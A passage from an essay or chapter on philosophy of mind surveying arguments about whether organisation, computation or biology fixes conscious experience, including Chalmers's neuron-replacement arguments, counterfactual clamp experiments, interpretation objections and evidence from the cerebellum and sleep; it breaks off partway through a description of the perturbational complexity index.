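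Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that Patricia and Paul Churchland objected that a table for a human mind would need at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ people. The number is so large because each combination of the parts' states needs its own entry, and 100 million on-off units already have 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which is about the Churchlands' figure. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody has reliable intuitions about a crowd of that size.

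With one person per neuron, we would need 86 billion people, about ten times the world's population. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson admit that such stories are unrealistic, partly because the citizens would get bored and careless, but think we can understand them well enough to ask whether the system would have a mind. Using one person per neuron also tests whether organisation matters better than Block's version does. Block's citizens take turns to update a single shared state, whereas each neuron in a brain has its own state and affects many others. A copy of the brain that reproduced every neuron's interactions might therefore feel something even if Block's nation felt nothing.

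Block concedes that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely than a crowd to have experiences. But each of us knows from our own case that a brain can have them, and we have no such evidence about crowds. He adds that people designed the nation's artificial body to imitate us, so we don't need pain to explain why it winces. These are good reasons not to assume that the nation feels pain, but they are not evidence that it doesn't.

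### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tried to break this stalemate by defending organisational invariance, the principle that if a system has experiences, any system with the same fine-grained organisation has exactly the same ones. To specify an organisation, we list the parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the present states and the inputs. These dependencies also cover what would happen with other inputs, so a replay of recorded activity doesn't have the same organisation. An exclusive-or net has the same organisation whether we build it from cells or from chips. The alternative net, in which one unit computes "or" and another computes "and", computes the same function with a different organisation.

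Chalmers used an older thought experiment. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, imagined replacing brain cells with chips that respond to every input as the cells did. He was criticising John Searle, who held that a system needs the right causal powers, and not just the right program, to mean anything by its words. Pylyshyn found it astonishing that, on Searle's view, you would probably keep talking exactly as before but gradually stop meaning anything. Chalmers asks instead what would happen to your experience.

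We can show why you would keep talking. Let s(t) be the states of all your neurons at time t, and x(t) the signals from your senses. Each neuron i follows some rule fᵢ:

sᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(s(t), x(t)).

If a chip follows the same rule as the neuron it replaces, every other neuron receives the same signals at the next step, and so on at every later step. The signals to your mouth are therefore the same, however many neurons we replace. (If some neurons behave randomly, the chips must match their probabilities.)

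Chalmers imagines someone at a basketball game who sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd roar and has a throbbing headache. His argument about fading experience has these steps:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of this person's brain would have no experience.
2. We could turn the brain into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time, keeping the organisation the same.
3. Somewhere along the way, experience would either vanish in a single step or fade.
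4. It would not vanish in a single step.
5. If it faded, there would be a stage at which the person was conscious and rational but wrong about almost everything they were experiencing.
6. Rational conscious beings cannot be that wrong about their experience.
7. So the silicon copy would have experience after all.

Chalmers calls the person at the halfway stage Joe. Joe praises the bright red uniforms but sees only a tepid pink, and he complains of a headache but feels only a slight twinge. His judgements stay exactly as they were even though his experience has faded, whereas when we fall asleep, our ability to judge our experience changes as it fades.

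Searle had suggested that someone in Joe's position might notice that he was going blind and try to cry out, only to hear his own voice say "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe's brain could produce this horrified thought. The remaining neurons behave as they did before, and the chips do what the replaced neurons did, so Searle would need thoughts that don't depend on anything happening in the brain.

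If the argument works when chips replace neurons, it also works when people do. Each person would have a radio and follow one neuron's rule, and the resulting crowd would enjoy the basketball game.

### The switch

The fading argument does not show that the silicon copy has the same experiences as the original. Perhaps it sees blue where the person sees red. The halfway stage might then see purple, and needn't be wrong about how vivid the colour is or which shades differ. Chalmers has a separate argument for this case:

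1. Suppose that the silicon copy would see blue where the person sees red.
2. Replace the brain a tenth at a time. Ten unnoticeable changes could not take someone from red to blue, so at least one of these steps makes a noticeable difference.
3. Take a person just before that step, install the silicon circuit beside the neural one it would replace, and add a switch between them.
4. Flipping the switch changes the colour the person experiences but leaves their organisation the same, so they don't notice.
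5. A rational person who was paying attention would notice such a change.
6. So the silicon copy would see red too.

We could flip the switch back and forth while the person stares at an apple, and the colours would "dance" without the person remarking on it. Chalmers replaces only a tenth of the brain because replacing half might create a new person, who would have no earlier colour to compare with the new one.

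He admits that the argument has loopholes. A switch between two similar shades of red may be too small to notice, and a change at the edge of vision might also be missed. The argument also doesn't rule out that running the same organisation much faster or slower could alter the colours a person sees, or that those colours might depend directly on the person's past. Few people would want to base a theory on any of these possibilities.

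Performing the experiment would not settle the matter. Chalmers says that he would report a constant shade of red and become even more convinced of his principle, but someone who believed that his colours were dancing would predict the same report.

### Whether anything could replace a neuron

A chip that copied only a neuron's spikes would be an imperfect replacement. Neurons also change with use and release nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through the surrounding tissue, and their synapses depend partly on astrocytes, cells that do not fire spikes. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that such details greatly restrict what could do a neuron's job. A replacement would also have to compute its response in time, because a late response would disrupt the activity around it, and simulating less than a millisecond of the interaction between two proteins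 already takes an enormous amount of computing.

Other researchers have similar doubts. *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, Alex O'Connor's interview with Anil Seth, argues that some neurons interact directly with metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism too.

Chalmers allows for chips that detect and release chemicals, and for replacing other cells if they matter. If silicon still couldn't do everything that neurons do, he says, there would be no silicon copy to serve as a counterexample to his principle that the same organisation gives the same experience. He is right, and Cao notes that her own argument is compatible with the principle. But his reply makes the principle less interesting, because if only living neurons can do everything that neurons do, it may be true without implying anything about machines.

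### How fine the copy must be

Chalmers requires the copy to match the brain in enough detail to determine how the person would behave in any situation. He thinks a description of neurons is probably detailed enough, and that a less detailed one might be. According to the forum post *Is the mind a program?*, a description that includes only which neurons fire must let us predict later firing from earlier firing, without any facts about the underlying chemistry. Lynn's models leave some of each neuron's activity unexplained. Part of that may be noise or come from neurons he didn't record, but part may depend on chemistry that the copy would have to include.

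| What the copy preserves | What might qualify |
|---|---|
| The right behaviour for every possible series of inputs | A gigantic table of answers |
| Each neuron's rule and connections | Chips, or people with radios |
| The chemistry inside and around each cell | Perhaps only living tissue |

The choice of grain is awkward for anyone who thinks that organisation alone matters. Many strange systems qualify if the grain is coarse, but if it is very fine, as Cao observes, the principle becomes hard to distinguish from the view that experience requires biology. She also mentions William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale's point that if we describe pain loosely enough for people and octopuses to share it, their brains may look alike at that level of detail too. If we describe the brains precisely enough to tell them apart, the pains may also differ.

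The replacement argument does not establish how closely a copy must match the brain's organisation to have the same experience. Suppose a surgeon replaces a small exclusive-or circuit in Joe's brain with one that is wired differently but computes the same function. If the timing is the same, the rest of the brain receives the same signals, and Joe still says that the uniforms are bright. If his judgements are reliable, his experience is unchanged, although the organisation inside the circuit is different. If the surgeon replaced larger and larger regions in this way, she would eventually replace the processes that make up Joe's judgements, and it would no longer be clear that he was judging anything. The argument is therefore most convincing for copies that preserve each neuron's role, and becomes weaker as the copies become coarser.

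### Whether anyone could be so wrong

Both arguments depend on the claim that a rational, attentive person could not be badly wrong about their own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denies that such errors are absurd. If a changed circuit at the back of the brain sends exactly the same signals to the front as before, we should expect introspection to miss any change in experience.

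People do sometimes make errors this large. People with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind from brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' judgement is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. Block has replied that Joe's introspection is malfunctioning too, since it leads him to believe that his faint experiences are vivid. Mogensen (2025) describes this reply in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* and agrees that we can't rule out a malfunction just because Joe's organisation is normal. Doing so would assume that normal organisation guarantees normal experience, which is the point in dispute.

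Chalmers regards the reliability of our judgements about experience as an empirical fact, but it is hard to see how anyone could have tested it in the way he needs. We learn about other people's experiences from what they say and do, and Joe says and does everything that a person with vivid experiences would, so if such errors occurred, nobody would report them.

He has a good reply to this kind of doubt. The molecules in our brains change all the time, so if experience could change without our noticing, the colours we see might be changing now. Someone who thinks that experience requires neurons can answer that we keep our neurons when their molecules change, but not when a chip replaces them. They still need a reason to think that neurons matter and the particular molecules in them don't. Seth attempts to give one in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025),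 where he argues that consciousness may depend on our being alive.

### Between vivid and absent

Another way to resist the fading argument is to deny that experience must either fade or vanish at a definite point. Mogensen compares the brain to a bronze statue of Aristotle. If we replaced tiny pieces of the statue with gold, it would at some stage become unclear whether the statue was still bronze, but it would never become a bronze of somebody else.

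Suppose that seeing the basketball game is a pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same but becomes less and less clearly brain activity. Halfway through, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other experience. He never sees tepid pink, so there is no faint experience for him to be wrong about. Once few enough neurons remain, he definitely has no experience.

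Mogensen needs a second assumption, because a surgeon might replace all of Joe's visual neurons first. We might then expect Joe to hear the crowd as before but see nothing, while still insisting that he could see. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that the activity behind hearing is conscious only as part of a pattern that covers the whole brain. If it is unclear whether the whole pattern is brain activity, it is equally unclear whether Joe hears anything.

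Both assumptions are controversial. Chalmers accepts something like the second but doubts, as many people do, that there are borderline cases of experience. We can easily imagine a faint pain, but it is much harder to imagine a state that is neither definitely a pain nor definitely painless. Mogensen replies that "brain" is a vague word, so anyone who identifies experience with brain activity already has a reason to accept borderline cases. Ruling them out in advance is close to assuming that the biological view is false.

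Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez defend sudden disappearance instead. They use an equation in which a small change has a large effect. Let H be the vividness of an experience, and let L measure how much active neural tissue is left, on a scale that can go below zero. H changes over time at the rate

LH + H³ − H⁵.

H can settle only where this rate is zero. One such value is H = 0, and the other stable one is given by

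H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L)) / 2.

When L is 0, this gives H = 1. When L falls to −0.25, the square root is zero and H is about 0.71. If L falls any further, the number under the square root becomes negative, so there is no positive solution and H drops to 0. Replacing one more neuron could therefore take someone from fairly vivid experience to none.

Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. H also falls through every value between 0.71 and 0, so the person would still have a faint experience for a while. He instead compares experience to a sentence about bright yellow socks, written repeatedly in ever fainter pencil. The sentence describes equally bright socks each time, until the writing is too faint to be a sentence. Similarly, the brain activity that carries an experience might degrade while the colours in the experience stay vivid until it ends.

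These replies show that someone can consistently hold that the material matters, but they have to accept large errors about experience, a sudden loss of experience, or borderline cases of it, all of which are strange. Most of us would find it simpler to suppose that Joe goes on enjoying the game, which gives organisational invariance some support, though less than Chalmers claims. In 1995 he thought the argument about the switch was the stronger one, but by 2010 he preferred the one about fading.

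### A law without an explanation

Even if the arguments succeed, they show only that organisation fixes experience given the laws of nature. Chalmers limits the conclusion in this way because fading and dancing experiences seem conceivable, however unlikely, and because both arguments start from the fact that a human brain has experiences, which we know from our own case and have not deduced from the brain's organisation. The arguments don't rule out a world with the same organisation and no experience at all, since that world contains no Joe who is conscious but mistaken.

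Dualists and physicalists can therefore both accept organisational invariance. For a dualist, it limits which properties a psychophysical law can link to experience. For a physicalist, it suggests that experience is the same thing as some feature of organisation, which brains and chips could share.

The principle would let us extend what we know about one system to others organised in the same way. If a woman with a burnt hand is in pain, her silicon duplicate would be too. But we cannot use the principle to work out what an octopus feels, because an octopus is organised differently from any human being. The principle also does not explain which features of the woman's organisation matter for her pain, or why being organised in that way should hurt.

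## Is computation the right level of description?

A computational functionalist would say the woman's pain depends on the computation her neurons carry out and on nothing else about them. Critics object that a computation consists partly of things that never happen, that it exists only for someone who interprets the machine, or that it leaves out the living tissue that experience requires.

### Replaying a brain

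What a system computes depends on both what it does and what it would have done with other inputs. If only the first input to the exclusive-or net is ever active, the net still computes exclusive-or, because it would have given the right output in the other three cases. Philosophers call facts about what would have happened "counterfactuals".

The neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum have tried to show that counterfactuals are a problem for computational functionalism. They began with a thought experiment in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), in which scientists record every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. Later, with no light, they force each neuron to repeat its recorded spikes, and she presses the button again. If the firing of neurons causes experience, she should see green.

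But the equipment now determines every spike, so we could block all her synapses and the neurons would fire as before. We could then cut out her visual cortex and keep cutting until every neuron sat in its own dish. Hardly anyone believes that scattered neurons see green. So either the experience stops at some point even though the firing never changes, or the firing did not cause it.

A functionalist can say that the experience stops as soon as the replay starts, because the neurons no longer affect one another and so the brain has lost its organisation. The same three researchers later found a version of the replay in which the neurons do still affect one another.

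### A clamp that injects no current

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, simulated a tiny visual system with two input nodes and five neurons, called a to e. Each neuron receives signals from three of the others. Green light turns on both nodes, which make a and b fire, and these trigger the other three neurons. Red light turns on one node and only b fires, while blue light turns on the other and only a fires. The network stands in for whatever computation the reader believes is enough for experience, since nobody thinks that five simulated neurons see anything.

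The researchers recorded the voltage of each neuron during green light. They then enforced the recording with a simulated voltage clamp, a standard laboratory device that measures a cell's voltage and corrects any departure from a target. Roughly,

injected current = k × (recorded voltage − present voltage),

where k is a large constant. If a cell's voltage falls below the recorded value, the clamp pushes it up. If the two match, the current is zero.

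| Light | Clamp | Neurons that fire | Current from the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | All five | None |
| Red | Off | b | None |
| None | On | All five | Replaces the input from both nodes |
| Red | On | All five | Replaces the input from the missing node |
| Green | On | All five | None |

In the first and last rows, the neurons fire at the same times and for the same reasons: the nodes excite a and b, which excite the others. But a red light would have produced a different response with the clamp off. The clamp makes every light produce the response to green, so the network's response no longer depends on colour. Gidon and his colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser".

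The functionalist now has two unattractive choices:

- If experience depends on the computation, then switching on the clamp changes the subject's experience or ends it, although the clamp injects nothing and the neurons affect one another as before.
- If the experience stays the same, it does not depend on what the network would have done in other conditions. A fixed sequence of states would then be enough, and almost anything, even a rock, goes through some fixed sequence of states.

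On an intermediate view, experience may require neurons that actually make one another fire, whatever they would have done under a red light. The clamped network meets this condition, but a rock does not. Accepting this view means giving up the claim that computation is what matters, because the clamped network's neurons make one another fire without carrying out the right computation.

### Maudlin's spare parts

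The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a similar argument in 1989. We can build a small version of it from the exclusive-or net. When the inputs are 1 and 0, unit A fires and then unit C. Suppose we replace the net with a timer that turns on A and then C, whatever the inputs are. This device does not compute exclusive-or. Now we add a spare copy of the net and a sensor that switches to it when the inputs are not 1 and 0. The enlarged device gives the right output in all four cases, so it does compute exclusive-or. Yet when the inputs are 1 and 0, the spare copy is not used.

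Maudlin described a machine called Olympia that does the same for a program supposed to produce experience. If running the program is enough for experience, plugging in the spare parts gives Olympia an experience and unplugging them takes it away. Maudlin thought that parts that do nothing during the run could not make such a difference.

Maudlin added possibilities to a playback, whereas Gidon and his colleagues remove them from a working network. Many people doubt that Olympia could feel anything, with or without the added parts. The newer version is harder to dismiss because the clamped subject has a complete, normally working brain.

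### Whether the clamp makes a difference

One reply is that the clamp is a real physical difference, since it has an electrode in every cell and constantly measures the voltage. A speed limiter has no effect on a car going 50 miles an hour, but the car still cannot reach 80. Functionalists define pain partly by what it would cause, so they can consistently say that a device that would block those effects matters. Two systems that differ in experience would then also differ physically, as supervenience requires. It remains odd that someone could lose an experience because of a device that has no effect on any of her neurons.

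Another reply is that the clamp is not part of the subject. A glass wrapped in foam will not break when we drop it, but we still call the glass fragile. Similarly, each clamped neuron still follows its old rule for responding to other neurons, and the clamp is one more outside influence, which happens to be zero. Gidon and his colleagues accept that spectacles that turn all light green would leave the brain's computation intact. They answer that it doesn't matter whether the clamp is inside or outside the brain, because a change of light shows that some states have become unreachable. But the functionalist can say that those states are unreachable for the brain and clamp together, and that only the brain's organisation counts.

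This works well when the clamp injects nothing. It works less well for the 2022 replay, in which the equipment overrides every neuron. The neurons still have their connections and rules, so the woman should still see green. If someone then cut the connections, she should stop seeing it, even though the connections were having no effect on the firing at that moment. This is the same problem Maudlin raised about idle machinery, except that the idle parts are now inside the brain.

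Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, propose that a possibility counts only if the part that would bring it about is also helping to produce what actually happens. A unit in an ordinary network meets this condition because the same unit that responds to the current input would have responded to a different one. The principle excludes idle machinery such as Olympia's spare copy.

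The principle is a reasonable answer to Maudlin, but its implications for the clamp are less clear. Removing a clamp that injects no current doesn't change the present activity, so the clamp also seems idle, and the subject should still see green. Yet in a companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) list "external clamping" among the things that make a system fail their test. They would need to explain why a clamp can remove experience if a spare part cannot add it. Supporters of integrated information theory, who tie experience to causal powers rather than computation, accept that the clamp would reduce experience.

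No experiment on a person could tell us who is right. The clamp also controls the neurons that move her finger, so she would press the button whatever she saw. Real neurons are also noisy, so a clamp on a living brain would have to keep injecting small currents to cancel the noise. The clamp could do nothing only in a simulation, and a simulation can show that a theory has a strange consequence, but not whether that consequence is false.

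Gidon and his colleagues suggest that experience may depend on "natural counterfactuals", such as how brain tissue would respond to a change in temperature or acidity. These depend on what the tissue is made of, so nobody can erase them without altering the brain. But if a clamped neuron keeps its natural dispositions, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also keep its disposition to respond to other neurons. A functionalist can therefore also say that experience depends on dispositions the clamped neuron keeps.

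### One circuit, two functions

Other critics say that no physical system computes anything until someone interprets its states. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) borrow an example from Spencer and colleagues, a circuit with two inputs and one output, each at 0 or 5 volts.

| First input | Second input | Output | If 5 V means "true" | If 0 V means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
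| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The circuit computes "and" on the first reading and "or" on the second. The exclusive-or net is just as ambiguous, because if we swap the meanings of firing and silence, it computes whether the two inputs are the same.

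Hilary Putnam, whose work in the 1960s did much to establish functionalism, argued in 1988 that even a rock can be described as running any program for a finite number of steps. Suppose a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define P as "r₁ or r₃" and Q as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through P, Q, P, Q, and so runs a program that alternates between two states. Since a rock never returns to exactly the same physical state, we can find such a definition for any finite series of steps. John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules would match the program.

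Bishop argues that if running the right program is enough for experience, and a rock runs every program, then a rock has every experience. He takes this as a reason to reject computational functionalism.

### What it takes to run a program

In the 1990s Chalmers replied that Putnam had made it too easy to count as running a program. Putnam's definitions of P and Q describe only what the rock did. A rock that really ran the program would also have gone from P to Q if it had started differently or if someone had disturbed it.

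Chalmers found that this condition was not strict enough. An object with a reliable clock and a dial that records how it started could still count as running almost any program that takes no inputs. So he also required each part of the computational state to correspond to a separate part of the object, with every part depending on the others in the right way. To run the four-unit memory network, a rock would need four distinct parts, each with two states, and all 16 combinations would have to lead to the right next state. For a network the size of a brain, there are far too many combinations for a rock to match by luck.

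The circuit with two readings meets both of Chalmers's conditions on either reading. But the readings differ only in which voltage we call "true". On both, the output voltage is high exactly when both input voltages are high. If experience depends on this pattern of causes, the choice of reading doesn't matter.

A choice about which states to group together is harder to deal with. The philosopher Oron Shagrir has discussed devices whose two inputs and one output can each be low, middle or high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and otherwise middle. The device computes "and" if we count middle as low, and "or" if we count middle as high. This time we have not swapped any names, and both descriptions correctly predict what the device would do with every input.

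Ma and Kanai deal with such cases by separating three decisions. The first is what to call the states, which is arbitrary and so can never be wrong. The second is where the system begins and ends and which variables to measure. Scientists make this choice, but it can be wrong because it leads to predictions about what will happen when they disturb the system. The third is how finely to divide the states, which Ma and Kanai think the system's own behaviour can settle. One method they mention is to choose the description with the most effective information, the quantity Hoel used to measure emergence.

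We can try this on the three-level device by setting its inputs to each combination equally often. The nine combinations give one high output, one low output and seven middle ones, or 0.99 bits. In the "and" description, the four combinations give one high output and three low ones, or 0.81 bits, and the "or" description gives the same value. The three-level description therefore has the highest value, and we can calculate this without deciding what the voltages mean.

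But using effective information rather than another measure is a choice, and Ma and Kanai admit that it depends on what one takes consciousness to be. They also leave open that one system might have experiences at more than one level of detail. An organism could then contain several subjects, which few people would expect.

### Organisation that nobody assigns

Ma and Kanai call their position intrinsic computational functionalism. They argue that if experience depends on computation, it depends on organisation that the system has however its states are labelled. They require that this organisation stay the same however its parts are renamed, and that the parts constrain one another, which shows in how they respond to disturbance. A strip of two metals that bends when warmed meets only the first condition, because it has one variable and so no parts to constrain one another. A Hopfield network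 meets both, but Ma and Kanai don't think it is conscious. They regard the conditions as necessary for experience, not sufficient.

Kanai and Ma show why behaviour alone is not enough with a system that has two registers, x and y, and an input u, each 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes the exclusive-or of the old x and u. The output is x. Suppose that both registers start at 0 and that u is 1 for a single step. The pair then runs through

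(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) …

and the output goes on alternating. A table that listed the right output for every series of inputs would behave in the same way. But if we reset y to 0 when the pair is at (0, 1), the alternation stops for good. The table has no y to reset, unless someone builds one into it. The table and the registers therefore compute the same function with different organisations, and Kanai and Ma think that a theory of consciousness must be able to tell them apart.

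### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that no such refinement can help. He accepts that a transistor can settle at 5 volts on its own, but says that treating a range of voltages as one symbol requires a "mapmaker", a living subject who already has experiences and has formed concepts from them. The same series of voltages could stand for a melody, the melody played backwards, or a list of share prices. He concludes that experience comes before computation, so computation cannot produce it. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of its physical make-up, not its program.

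The melody is a single sequence of events, like the states of the rock. Ma and Kanai reply that a working device has many possible sequences, and that a description of how they depend on one another can be false. Lerchner thinks picking out the device's states already involves a mapmaker. Describing those states does take a scientist, but so does describing the orbits of the planets, which existed before there were astronomers.

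The disagreement is partly about the word "computation". If it means manipulating symbols that have a meaning for someone, Lerchner is right that it presupposes a mind. But Chalmers's principle refers only to parts, states and causes, so a functionalist could drop the word and keep the view. Ma and Kanai accept that some readers may then prefer to call it something else.

Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because of its voltage, not because anything hurts. This is true, but a neuron also fires because of its voltage. He would say that in a brain, the experience is itself a physical process and so has physical effects. A functionalist can say the same about the organised activity of a chip, so Lerchner needs another reason to treat brains and chips differently.

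He offers one in the example of photosynthesis. A computer that simulates a leaf produces no glucose, but one that simulates the four-unit memory network does complete damaged patterns. Neither example shows whether experience is more like glucose or more like memory.

Arguments from interpretation refute the view that a system has an experience whenever someone can match its states to a program. Experience could still depend on causal organisation, but the arguments show that defenders of this view need a rule for choosing the right level of detail.

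### What living tissue might add

The remaining critics accept that brains compute but doubt that computation is enough for experience. According to Ma and Kanai, Ned Block (2026) contrasts the computational role with its biological realiser, or "meat". We can't tell by introspection which of the two our experience depends on, because in us they always occur together. Block has pointed out that the answer affects how we judge animals and AI systems. A sophisticated AI system may be a better candidate for experience than a bee if roles matter most, but the bee is the better candidate if biological mechanisms do.

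Anil Seth thinks consciousness depends on being alive. He sees the brain's most basic task as predicting and controlling the state of the body, such as its temperature and blood oxygen, and emotions as experiences of how well this is going. This regulation continues inside each cell, which has to keep rebuilding itself, so Seth sees no level at which a program could be separated from the living material. He also observes that a program gives the same result however long the computer pauses between steps, whereas life runs in continuous time. The contrast is not absolute, since embryos can resume growing after years in a freezer, though presumably nothing has experiences while frozen.

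Bishop and Nasuto describe how closely a neuron's signals depend on its energy supply. Much of the energy goes to pumps that push ions back across the membrane so the cell can keep firing. ATP, the molecule that powers the pumps, also leaks out of the cell and breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons less active. A neuron's response therefore depends partly on how active it and its neighbours have recently been. If metabolism matters only because it changes when neurons fire, functionalists can treat it like the other chemistry that the chips copy in Chalmers's thought experiment.

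Bishop and Nasuto think that experience requires something to matter to the system, and that nothing matters to a system unless its own survival is at stake. Nasuto and others grew rat neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a small robot, which the neurons helped to steer. Bishop and Nasuto report no sign of understanding, and conclude that living neurons are not enough without a body they help to maintain. But these neurons also lacked the organisation of a rat's brain, so a functionalist would have predicted the same result.

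Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, who co-authored the replay experiments, argue that brains do compute, but in a special way. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts this with a digital computer, where each level hides the one below, so a programmer does not need to know how the transistors work. In a brain, ion channels affect spikes, and spikes change the surrounding chemicals and electric fields, which then affect the channels. Discrete events such as spikes mix with continuous ones such as the flow of ions, and the energy supply limits all of them. According to Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism*, they think that brains entangle their levels to save energy.

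As Research in Estonia (2026) describes their view, Milinkovic and Aru argue that anyone who wanted to build a conscious machine would have to ask what kind of physical system it should be, not just which algorithm to run. They do not claim that only carbon-based life can be conscious. They connect their proposal with features of experience such as unity and sensitivity to context. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that they have not yet shown why experience needs these kinds of processing, which might just be how evolution happened to build conscious animals.

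Part of their claim is easy to test, because if the levels of a brain are inseparable, a description at one level should predict poorly. Lynn's models predicted the activity of mouse neurons well from the activity of other whole neurons, so the levels seem fairly separable for predicting neural activity.

### What evidence would count

Evidence about experience is harder to get. Here is what might support each proposal:

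| | What computation leaves out | A finding that would support this |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The biological mechanisms that fill the roles | Experiences that resemble one another when their mechanisms do, even if their roles differ |
| Seth | Cells and bodies that keep themselves alive | Consciousness that fails when this upkeep is disturbed, although the computation a rival theory relies on continues |
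| Milinkovic and Aru | The entanglement of levels, and their energy supply | Consciousness that fails when the levels stop affecting one another, although that computation continues |

Anaesthesia is a natural place to look for the last two. Suppose the brains of anaesthetised patients kept doing everything that is enough for experience according to some computational theory, and the patients later reported no experience. If researchers could rule out that the patients had experiences and forgot them, this would count against the theory. If the same biological process had stopped in every case, it would be an obvious candidate for something else that experience requires.

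A functionalist could still answer that the theory had the wrong computation. People's reports depend on signals in their brains, so if an anaesthetic changes what they report, it has changed some of those signals and therefore some computation. If a change in the tissue left all the signals the same, nobody would report a difference, as with Chalmers's switch. Such experiments can therefore count against particular computational theories, but they cannot show whether computation of some kind is enough for consciousness.

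Biologists might choose between the views less directly. If metabolism explained many facts about experience that theories of computation had to treat as coincidences, we would have a good reason to think that metabolism matters. Seth attempts this in his account of emotion, which links the unpleasantness of hunger and breathlessness to threats to the body. It predicts that changing the signals from inside the body will change how people feel.

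### Whether biology narrows the explanatory gap

If Seth is right that only living things have experiences, that would partly answer which systems have them, and it would rule out laptops. It might also help explain why experiences tend to be good or bad for the creature that has them.

We would still not know why being alive should feel like anything. The simulation of the minimal bacterium JCVI-syn3A explains its life cycle without reference to experience. If metabolism were enough for experience, the bacterium would have some. Bishop and Nasuto come close to accepting this when they call consciousness an intrinsic property of living organisation. If metabolism is not enough, experience must also depend on something that changes when a person falls into dreamless sleep, since she is as alive then as when awake.

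The zombie argument applies to biology as much as to computation. A zombie has the same metabolism, ion flows and electric fields as its conscious twin, and the same natural counterfactuals. If we can conceive of a zombie without contradiction, we cannot deduce experience from any of these. Lerchner does not claim otherwise. He treats experience as a given in living things and says that his argument needs no theory of consciousness, so he does not close the gap between physics and experience. Kanai and Ma say that their account does not address the hard problem.

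So far, appealing to biology has mostly moved the explanatory gap. We now ask why a certain kind of metabolism should come with pain, where before we asked this about a certain computation. Computational functionalism leaves the same question open, so this is not an argument for it.

Moving the gap can still be progress for a physicalist who accepts identities that nobody can derive and wants to know which one is true. If pain is a process in living cells, then Levine's creatures with hydraulic nerves don't feel pain, unless their valves are also alive. We would accept that identity because it fit what we know about humans and animals better than the alternatives, even if nobody could see why a process in a cell should be painful.

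## Which neural interactions go with experience

Researchers still have to find out which neural process goes with experience, whether the two are identical or linked by a basic law. The cerebellum rules out the simplest guess, that experience appears once enough neurons work together.

### Most of the brain's neurons

The cerebellum lies under the back of the brain and helps to coordinate movement. It has over 50 billion neurons (Fiez and Stoodley, 2024, *Small but Mighty*), more than half of the brain's 86 billion and more than twice as many as the cerebral cortex, the folded sheet that covers most of the brain. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who came to hospital feeling dizzy and turned out to have no cerebellum. She had not walked unaided until she was seven and was still unsteady, but she was married with a daughter, could describe her symptoms, and was clearly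 conscious.

People like her do not have normal abilities. Some reports suggest otherwise, but Fiez and Stoodley call this a "neuromyth" because every well-studied case involves problems with movement and also with thinking, such as delayed language. The evidence is also thin. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* notes that many people with the condition die early and that most have small remnants of a cerebellum. Still, someone can lack nearly all of these neurons and have experiences, while a much smaller injury to the upper brainstem can put a person in a coma.

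This evidence concerns the experiences that a person can report. It doesn't rule out that a cerebellum has experiences of its own, though nobody has found a reason to think so.

The wiring may explain the difference. Neurons in the cortex excite one another over short and long distances. The cerebellum consists of many small circuits that work in parallel, and its output cells inhibit their targets. One part of the cerebellum has little direct influence on another, although signals travel in loops between the cerebellum and the cortex.

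### The same neurons, awake and asleep

Sleep lets researchers compare the same brain with and without experience. Cortical neurons fire almost as often in dreamless sleep as in quiet wakefulness, but large groups of them fall silent together about once a second. In 2005 Marcello Massimini, Giulio Tononi and colleagues tested how this affects the neurons' interactions. They held a magnetic coil against volunteers' heads and used a brief pulse to make a small patch of cortex fire. When the volunteers were awake, activity spread from the patch to regions several centimetres away. In dreamless sleep the first response was stronger, but it died out quickly and did not spread.

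The perturbational complexity index turns this observation into a number. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, describe the procedure:

1. Deliver a magnetic pulse every two seconds or so, and record the response with 60 electrodes on the scalp.
2. Estimate which patches of cortex produced the response. For each patch and moment, write 1 if the pulse reliably changed the activity there and 0 if it did not.
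3. Measure how far a computer could compress the resulting table of 1s and 0s.

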